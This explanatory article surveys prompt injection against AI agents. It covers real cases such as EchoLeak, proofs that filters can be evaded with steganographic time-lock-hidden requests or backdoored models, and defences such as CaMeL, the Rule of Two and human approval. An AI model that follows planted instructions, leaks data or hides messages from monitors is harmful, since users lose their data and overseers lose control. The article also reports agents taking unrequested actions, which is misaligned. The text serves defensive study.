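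OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and to read confirmation requests carefully. It also suggested giving specific instructions, because a request to review all emails and "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to redirect the agent. Following this advice limits the damage when both the model and its filters miss an attack.

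### Failures in products

Researchers have also demonstrated injections against widely used office software. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal material and follow the attacker's instructions. Private data could then leave the company without the employee clicking on anything.

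The researchers got an email past Microsoft's injection classifier and also got around restrictions on links and on the addresses from which the application could load content. EchoLeak therefore required several defences to fail in sequence, which a sufficiently careful attacker could arrange. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said no customers had been affected.

A later flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-21520, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The security firm Capsule Security showed that text entered in a form could make the agent processing it send out customer data. Microsoft released a fix in January 2026. Filling in a form is even easier than writing to an employee, and an agent that handles public enquiries has to read whatever people submit.

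These cases show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often criminals use them. Researchers found both flaws and reported them to Microsoft before publishing.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In 2026, Google's security researchers looked for real prompt injections by searching Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI systems. Much of what they found was harmless or merely self-interested, such as jokes, attempts to influence summaries, and messages meant to keep AI tools away from a site. Fewer pages contained text meant to make an agent leak data or destroy files, and the methods were mostly crude. The number of these malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

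That growth started from a small number, so the rate does not show how likely an agent is to meet a malicious page. The archive also leaves out private email, company documents and pages behind a login. An attacker who wants one company's data is more likely to use those channels, as in EchoLeak, than a public page.

False positives are especially important for the probes because malicious pages are rare. Even a filter that wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000 would probably raise far more false alarms than correct ones. For its injection tests, Anthropic reports how many attacks its filters stop, but not how often they interrupt harmless work. A developer would need both figures to decide how strict to make the filters.

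## Are there limits that no filter can pass?

Attackers have found ways past most of the filters that researchers have tested, but a better filter might still stop them. Several groups have studied mathematically whether a perfect filter could exist. Their results rule out certain kinds of perfect filter, but only under specific assumptions, which people often omit when they repeat the conclusions.

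A filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. A meaningful proof therefore has to require that the filter also lets harmless text through.

### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a model can exist with harmful prompts that no filter can recognise if it runs much faster than the model. The filter can query the model during the filter's training but can't see inside it. Most filters get less computing time than the model, because companies want them to be quick and cheap.

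The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps, which extra computers can't speed up. In the standard version, the solver squares a number r again and again, t times in all, and each time keeps only the remainder after dividing by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker chose n as the product of two secret prime numbers, and knowing them gives a shortcut. Take r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets the remainders 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11, so the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 powers. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves 24 when divided by 40, so the maker can calculate 2²⁴ instead and get the same remainder, 16. In real puzzles, n has hundreds of digits and t can be in the billions, but the shortcut still takes only a few thousand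 multiplications.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A text generator draws its words at random, so the attacker can replace the random draws with the bits of the hidden message. If two words are equally likely to come next, for instance, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. Encrypted bits look random, so the prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter runs out of time before it can detect the request.

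The theorem depends on the unproved but widely held assumption that such puzzles are as slow to solve as they seem. A bigger limitation is that it shows only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues designed theirs to decode these messages, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, such as the flaw that let a thief steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

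Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) states that researchers have proven guardrails "will always be vulnerable" to requests hidden in puzzles. The theorem doesn't prove this for commercial models. These models can read some codes that a small filter can't, but the filter can still block text that looks encoded, along with some harmless text it mistakes for code. In the theorem, a filter can't do this because the prompt looks ordinary.

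A separate theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harmful message is locked inside the answer, and unlocking it would take longer than any practical filter could run. The answer still counts as harmful because the proof defines harm by what happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can calculate. Ball and colleagues' example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They also note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore places no limit on a filter that searches answers for a stored password.

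A filter could also try to destroy a hidden message by rewording every prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the message can survive the rewording, as a good digital watermark would. But nobody yet knows how to make a watermark that provably survives every rewording.

### A stronger filter, or one that sees inside

The theorem about prompts does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, since that filter could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then have to make the filter safe, and if it could do that, it might as well use the filter in place of the model. Red Hat adds that such a filter would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process.

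The objection about safety is weaker than it looks because a filter only has to return a verdict. Its developers can train it for that alone and give it no tools, so a planted instruction might cause a wrong verdict but couldn't make the filter send an email.

Giving a filter extra computing time doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, though. Ball and colleagues prove two more theorems that hold for any filter with a practical running time, however fast the model is. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the model can read. Both theorems assume a model that cooperates with attackers, for example because someone sabotaged its training.

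All these theorems concern filters that examine only the model's inputs and outputs. They don't rule out checks on the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe. A model that has decoded a hidden request must represent it somewhere in its activations, and a probe might detect it there. But this isn't guaranteed, and a sabotaged model might represent the request in a form that the probe wasn't trained on.

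### Judging text by its meaning

Other limits do not depend on computing time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge an output by its meaning, such as what a piece of code would do. They apply Rice's 1953 theorem about undecidable questions, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The theorem implies that whether a program will behave in a given way is undecidable, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

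To see why, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will delete files. Someone could give it a program that runs a calculation and then deletes files. The program would delete files only if the calculation ends, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether it ends. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, generalize this. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, because a finite number of errors could be fixed with a list of corrections, making the filter exact.

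| Policy | Can enforcement be exact? |
|---|---|
| Block answers that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block every program that would ever take a harmful action, and no other | No |
| The same, for programs that must finish within a known number of steps | Yes, by running them |
| Stop a running program just before it takes a listed action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |
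| Any fixed policy on answers of limited length | Yes, in principle |

The last row matters because real models limit the length of their answers. The number of possible answers is therefore finite, and in principle a filter could look up the correct verdict for each one in a complete list. Nobody could write that list, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens.

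Glukhov and colleagues agree that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They therefore prove another result that covers answers of limited length. It assumes that a user and a model can use any code, and that a forbidden answer is still forbidden when encoded. Any harmless sentence then stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that reads only the answer can't determine which code was used, so it must block everything or allow everything.

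This strong conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. The model must be able to apply any code without mistakes, and the user must explain the code to it, usually in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Harmful wholes made of permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then puts them together. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but ordinary backup software also includes a function that encrypts files. Even a filter that judges each answer correctly would pass every piece, as with the divided tasks in the tests of Fable 5.1.

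Even a filter that allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", can let through one bit of a forbidden text with each answer. By this reasoning, an output filter can prevent all leaks only if it allows a single answer, which would make the model useless. But at eight bits per character, extracting a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. A company could notice that many questions, and an input filter might block them.

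The user must also know how the pieces fit together. A filter may let a model print every letter of the alphabet, but the letters only help someone who already knows what to spell. The attack is therefore most useful to people with some expertise, and Glukhov and colleagues say its practical risk must be judged case by case.

### Behaviour that training leaves behind

Refusal training has a theoretical limit of its own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

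P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

Training makes the weight α very small, but a prompt can raise it again. A model continues a text in the manner in which it began, so each sentence that the bad part would be more likely to write shifts the weight towards that part. Wolf and colleagues calculate how many such sentences are enough:

number of sentences = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

β measures how different the two parts' sentences are, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still differ from the bad part's. The paper estimates ranges for α and β in some Llama models. With typical values from those ranges, such as an α of one in 500 million and a β of 10, and with ε at 1%, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

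The formula also covers output filters that have the model write several answers and pick the most acceptable. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds about half a sentence to the length of the attack needed. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour does more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the length of that prompt.

Wolf and colleagues retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and gave its sentences to the ordinary chat version. The chat version became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the number the theory predicted.

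For the theorem to show that a behaviour can be prompted out of a model, the behaviour must have a non-zero probability, and the model must also have a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinct from the good part as the text grows. Every possible behaviour meets the first condition, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract such a bad part from a real model, so they used the retrained copy as a stand-in. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the attacker's prompt before the model reads it.

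### The 2026 proof about fixed guardrails

The best-known claim of such a limit in 2026 came from a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026, and NIST publicised the proof in June, saying that whatever rules a developer sets, some prompt would get the system to break them.

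The proof in the 2025 version adapts a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that can print a given text. A very short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but most long texts can't be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself. Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of rules, there is some large number n such that the rules can't prove that any particular text needs a program longer than n. If they could, a program shorter than n could search through all possible proofs, find the first text proved to need a program longer than n, and print that text, which would contradict the proof.

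Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts and concludes that some truth about them is unprovable. This is correct for prompts of unlimited length, but the truth is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, which a filter doesn't need to know to block it. For example, a filter that blocks everything is a finite set of rules that stops every prompt, although the same truths remain unprovable. So the proof doesn't show that a harmful prompt will get through. The version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length, has another gap. In one case, it counts a false unprovable statement as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem is about true ones.

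The conclusion may still hold for guardrails that people would want to use, but the tests with adaptive attackers are much better evidence for it than this proof. Some readers have also exaggerated what the proof shows. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, told its customers that guardrails "can never provide robust cybersecurity". NIST's announcement is more careful. It says that the proof gives attackers no method of attack, and Vassilev's stated goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

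*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sounder, computer-checked proof about defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Suppose a score measures how unsafe the model's response to a prompt would be, and only scores below 0.5 are acceptable. Suppose also that the defence leaves every acceptable prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Since it leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, it must also leave unchanged a prompt that scores exactly 0.5, which is not acceptable. If the risk rises steeply enough beyond that point, some clearly unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting.

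However, the main theorem does not apply to an ordinary filter, because such a filter passes one prompt and blocks another that is almost the same. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output filters, refusal training and human review.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

People who hope for a permanent fix to prompt injection often point to SQL injection, the older attack it was named after. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and its carelessly written software pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, then add a command of their own. The database receives all of this with nothing marking which words came from the programmer, so it may show the visitor every customer's orders.

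A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command in advance with an empty slot for the name, and the database treats anything in the slot as a name. If a visitor types a command there, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led developers to adopt better methods.

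A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the text before it, and David C argues in the National Cyber Security Centre post that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed in the same way. A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can usually repair one, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

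The post gives an argument from how current models work, not a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to supply one. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. They ask how reliably anyone could tell from a vector whether it came from a trusted instruction or untrusted text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

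error = ½ × (1 − D)

D measures how different the two sets of vectors are, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.

When the model first reads the text, some vectors from a user's request and a stranger's email are certain to overlap, because a word such as "forward" gets the same vector in both. The model then adjusts each vector to its context, which could separate the two sets. Pant and colleagues assume that the sets never separate completely, and their argument about these later vectors depends on that assumption. Their main theorem shows that a finite amount of training can't certify that a model will handle every possible encoding of a text correctly, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail on one.

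The theorem doesn't apply to models that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design, and researchers are working on ways to bring models closer to that separation. Red Hat describes a technique called ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so the word "forward" has one vector in a request and another in an email. Attackers exploit ordinary role tags by changing the style of their text, but this doesn't remove the rotation, because the application decides which text counts as data.

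But the rotation only marks the text, and the model still has to learn to treat marked text as data. Red Hat calls the technique promising but not yet perfect. It also reports that training models to rank instructions by source, without changing the vectors, improved results by 10% to 63%, depending on the test. The best score was still only about 95%.

Even perfect marking would not settle what an agent should do with a request in an email. A database never has to run a customer's name as a command, but a useful mail assistant sometimes has to act on what a message asks. For example, a user may well want it to send a colleague the file that the colleague asked for.

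### An imperfect filter can still be useful

None of these proofs shows that filters fail often. Amer and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that undecidability puts no minimum on the average error rate. Their filter has a finite list of outputs that covers 99% of what a model actually produces. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. It therefore never misses a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time, even if the policy is undecidable. However, the list would be far too long to write, and no single algorithm could produce such lists for every model.

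For an attacker who searches for the exceptions, Amer and colleagues use a different calculation:

expected loss per use ≥ P(the use is an attack) × P(the attack succeeds) × loss per success

Suppose the product in the earlier example, which faces 100 attacks among a million uses a day, loses at least $50,000 each time an attack succeeds. If 4% of attacks succeed, the expected loss is at least $200,000 a day. An imperfect filter that lowers the success rate to 0.4% reduces this to at least $20,000. If attackers then adapt and the success rate returns to 4%, the benefit disappears. The filter's value therefore depends on how hard it is for attackers to adapt, which none of the proofs measures.

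Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit. The computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can identify every computer virus, but companies still use antivirus programs because they stop many common viruses. The limits also don't apply to some narrow tasks, such as keeping listed secrets from leaking, which the output filter did in 15,000 attacks.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a filter generally can't exactly enforce a rule that forbids a system from ever producing text with a certain meaning or effect, because it will either miss some violations or block some permitted text. They recommend that people who write rules or contracts instead specify an acceptable error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to. They also want every safety assessment to include the harm from wrongly blocked answers, since a filter can withhold a warning or a remedy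 that somebody needs.

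## What protects a system when the filter is wrong?

Filters reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Developers can also limit what an agent is able to do, which reduces the harm when a planted instruction or an unlucky random draw makes it act wrongly.

Suppose a shop's support agent can issue refunds, and ordinary code rejects any refund above €50 and any after the twentieth in a day. The shop can then lose at most €1,000 a day through refunds, whatever the model writes. A filter that catches 99% of fraudulent refunds doesn't limit the loss, because a refund it misses could be for any amount. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker get past a rule that blocks an action every time, because the success rate p in the formula for repeated attempts is then zero, and 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ is zero for any number of attempts k. This holds at any temperature and for any model, because the code checks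 only the action, not the text that led to it.

But the check has to be sound. Narisetty and colleagues compare such checks to the reference monitor, a security concept from the 1970s. A reference monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. If the shop's agent can also issue store credit through a tool with no limit, the €1,000 cap offers little protection.

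### A plan that a stranger's text can't change

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but reads only what the user writes. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes results along. It gives each piece of untrusted text a placeholder name, so the privileged model can request a summary of "$VAR1" without reading the email it stands for.

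Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. In CaMeL, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter then runs the program line by line. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

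```
email = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address", email)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

| Step | What happens | What planted text in the email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The privileged model reads the request and writes the program | Nothing, because the model never sees the email |
| Fetch | The interpreter gets the email and labels it untrusted | Nothing |
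| Extract | The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter also labels untrusted | The address |
| Check | Before sending, ordinary code checks whether the address is one the user's rules trust | Nothing, and an unknown address needs the user's approval |

An email containing an instruction to forward password resets may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for sending mail, and the program has no line that forwards anything. The planted text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Under the original two-model pattern, the message would then go to the attacker. This would do little harm if the message were a reminder, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the user might have asked the assistant to send Bob a document.

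CaMeL closes this gap with the check in the last row. Its labels, called capabilities, record where each value came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The privileged model still samples its words at random, so it can misunderstand the user and write a bad program, but the same checks apply to that program.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. The same model completed 84% without a defence. They also report that no attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended model. Part of the cost of these extra tokens may be avoidable, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program, and a small,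 cheap model could do it on the user's own computer.

CaMeL also requires developers to specify in each tool's description exactly what the tool returns. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's privileged model must write code for results it will never see.

### No agent with all three capabilities

A developer can limit data theft without a special interpreter by following Willison's warning against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. An attacker needs all three, because untrusted content can carry instructions to the agent and external communication gets the private data out.

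Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting files or making payments. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should find another reliable check.

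Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant in three ways.

| Property removed | How the assistant would work |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data |
| External communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

An assistant without access to private data is little help with a real inbox. Letting it read only trusted senders' mail works better, but a trusted sender may forward a stranger's message, or someone may break into the sender's account. Restricting who the assistant can email leaves it mostly useful, because it can still read and summarise everything.

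An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data. It can then gain access to internal systems, but only after the software permanently turns off its outside communication, because the agent may already have read a planted instruction.

The rule is harder to follow when users assemble their own agents. Each tool may be harmless alone, and no vendor sees the combination. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that had all three capabilities. It could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

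### Permissions and outgoing traffic

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. A default-deny rule applies the same idea to individual tool calls by blocking any that are not explicitly allowed. A list of forbidden actions is weaker because an attacker needs only one dangerous action that the list's author forgot.

Progent, the system that Narisetty and colleagues attacked, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against such rules. A developer can place it between an agent and its tools without rebuilding the agent. Its developers report that it cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so the code may enforce a bad rule. Progent also had large drawbacks when Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model. Under attack, the share of tasks completed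 fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Limits on outgoing traffic are useful even when an agent has no obvious way to send anything. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an attacker can have an assistant display an image whose web address contains stolen data. The user's browser then requests the image from the attacker's server, which delivers the data without a click. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. Willison therefore recommended that assistants show links and images only from approved sites.

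OpenAI offers a strict version of this in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features. The setting doesn't stop planted text from influencing an answer. It is optional, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

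Coding agents can run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, users of the agent OpenClaw have to turn on its sandbox themselves, and its documentation warns that the boundary isn't perfect.

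### Human approval

Rules don't settle every case, such as an email to an unknown address, and many systems then ask the user to approve the action. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the evidence since then mostly supports him.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its programming agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone says little about whether users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic also had an outside firm run a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

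The testers had less to lose than real programmers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most approvals with its tool-call classifier. Neither point explains why the testers caught fewer commands as the session went on. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers rejected only six that it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, so for commands like these, a tired reviewer adds very little to a filter.

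People make better approval decisions when they are asked few, clear questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Nobody was attacking the agent, but seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 60% of the unrequested ones.

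Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules were more permissive, and Yan assigned some of them to this group later, without randomisation. The few "never" rules blocked 31 actions without participants having to decide.

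What an approval prompt displays matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line.

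Users may pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked to approve each command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably just wanted a better plan, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, asking someone to review one plan they can understand seems a better use of their attention than asking them about fifty commands.

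### What hard rules leave open

CaMeL and similar designs treat the user's words as trusted, so they don't protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They can also fail if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text into a request.

They also control only actions, not the content of answers. A planted sentence can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary of a contract, and the software will show the summary to the user because that action is permitted. CaMeL's stated aims exclude this kind of attack. A wrong answer that arises by chance gets through in the same way.

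An attacker can also do harm with permitted actions, such as mailing the payroll to the whole staff or changing a vending machine's prices. A tighter rule would help in both cases, but someone has to think of it first. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, a related system that also labels data, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

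Software that tracks data can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a stranger's email mentions money. If the email doesn't mention money, the program skips that line and the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves demonstrated two other ways information could leak, one of which uses errors an attacker triggers on purpose.

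### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Protecting each agent in a group doesn't always protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third sent the message.

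The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent added a line to its program and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email.

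Multi-CaMeL lets an agent pass instructions and data to another agent only through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. These were static attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Multi-CaMeL's design is therefore a better reason to trust it than the zero success rate. The current version also has the same gap in tracking data as CaMeL.

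Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

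The attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can influence which one the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screen against the page's code and against a second model's reading, but they describe such checks as probabilistic and designed attacks against both.

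*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that restores a firmer limit by checking the web requests and tool calls that the agent's actions produce. With an approved map of a website, COBRA can allow one operation on the site and block another. It still can't judge the meaning of free text or detect when a valid request has a harmful effect, and filters have much the same gaps.

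### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL lost only seven percentage points on AgentDojo, but that benchmark suits a fixed plan because an agent can work out every step of most tasks from the user's request. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way.

They wrote 60 longer tasks that the agent can finish only by following instructions from an outside source. For example, an agent trying to buy something might find an instruction on the shop's page to log in first, and have to fetch a one-time code from the user's email. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

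| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT (starts from a plan but can revise it) | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 1.7% | 0.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. This was almost inevitable, because every task required something that the design forbids. A normal day's work also includes tasks that the design allows, so the result doesn't predict how CaMeL would do there. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, although designs like CaMeL rely on the user for unclear cases. But the result does show the design's main drawback, which is that an assistant that can't react to what it reads can't do many of the things people want from it.

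Filters did no better than hard rules in this test. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter removed most of the agent's usefulness because they misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. DRIFT kept far more of the agent's usefulness than either filter did, at a similar attack success rate.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. On average, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. Better models can probably foresee more of what might happen and write a branch for it. But most of the remaining failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, and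 foresight can't cover every such case. One member of the team also helped create CaMeL, so independent tests would be useful.

*INFUSE* (2026) independently adapted Progent and CaMeL's central idea to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks, and the Progent adaptation cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Both adaptations were simplified, so the results are stronger evidence against them than against the original systems. The results also suggest that a design that works with a few well-defined tools may not work on a command line, where one command can do almost anything.

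Even a simple request can be hard to secure if the agent has to act on a stranger's text. For example, a user may want the assistant to add an event to the calendar whenever an email is an invitation. A plan can include that condition, but the date, the place and the decision to add the event all depend on the email. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such designs.

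### Adoption

Li and colleagues think nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use. Narisetty and colleagues are more optimistic about installing them, noting that rule checkers such as Progent can already work with existing agents, at least as prototypes, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent.

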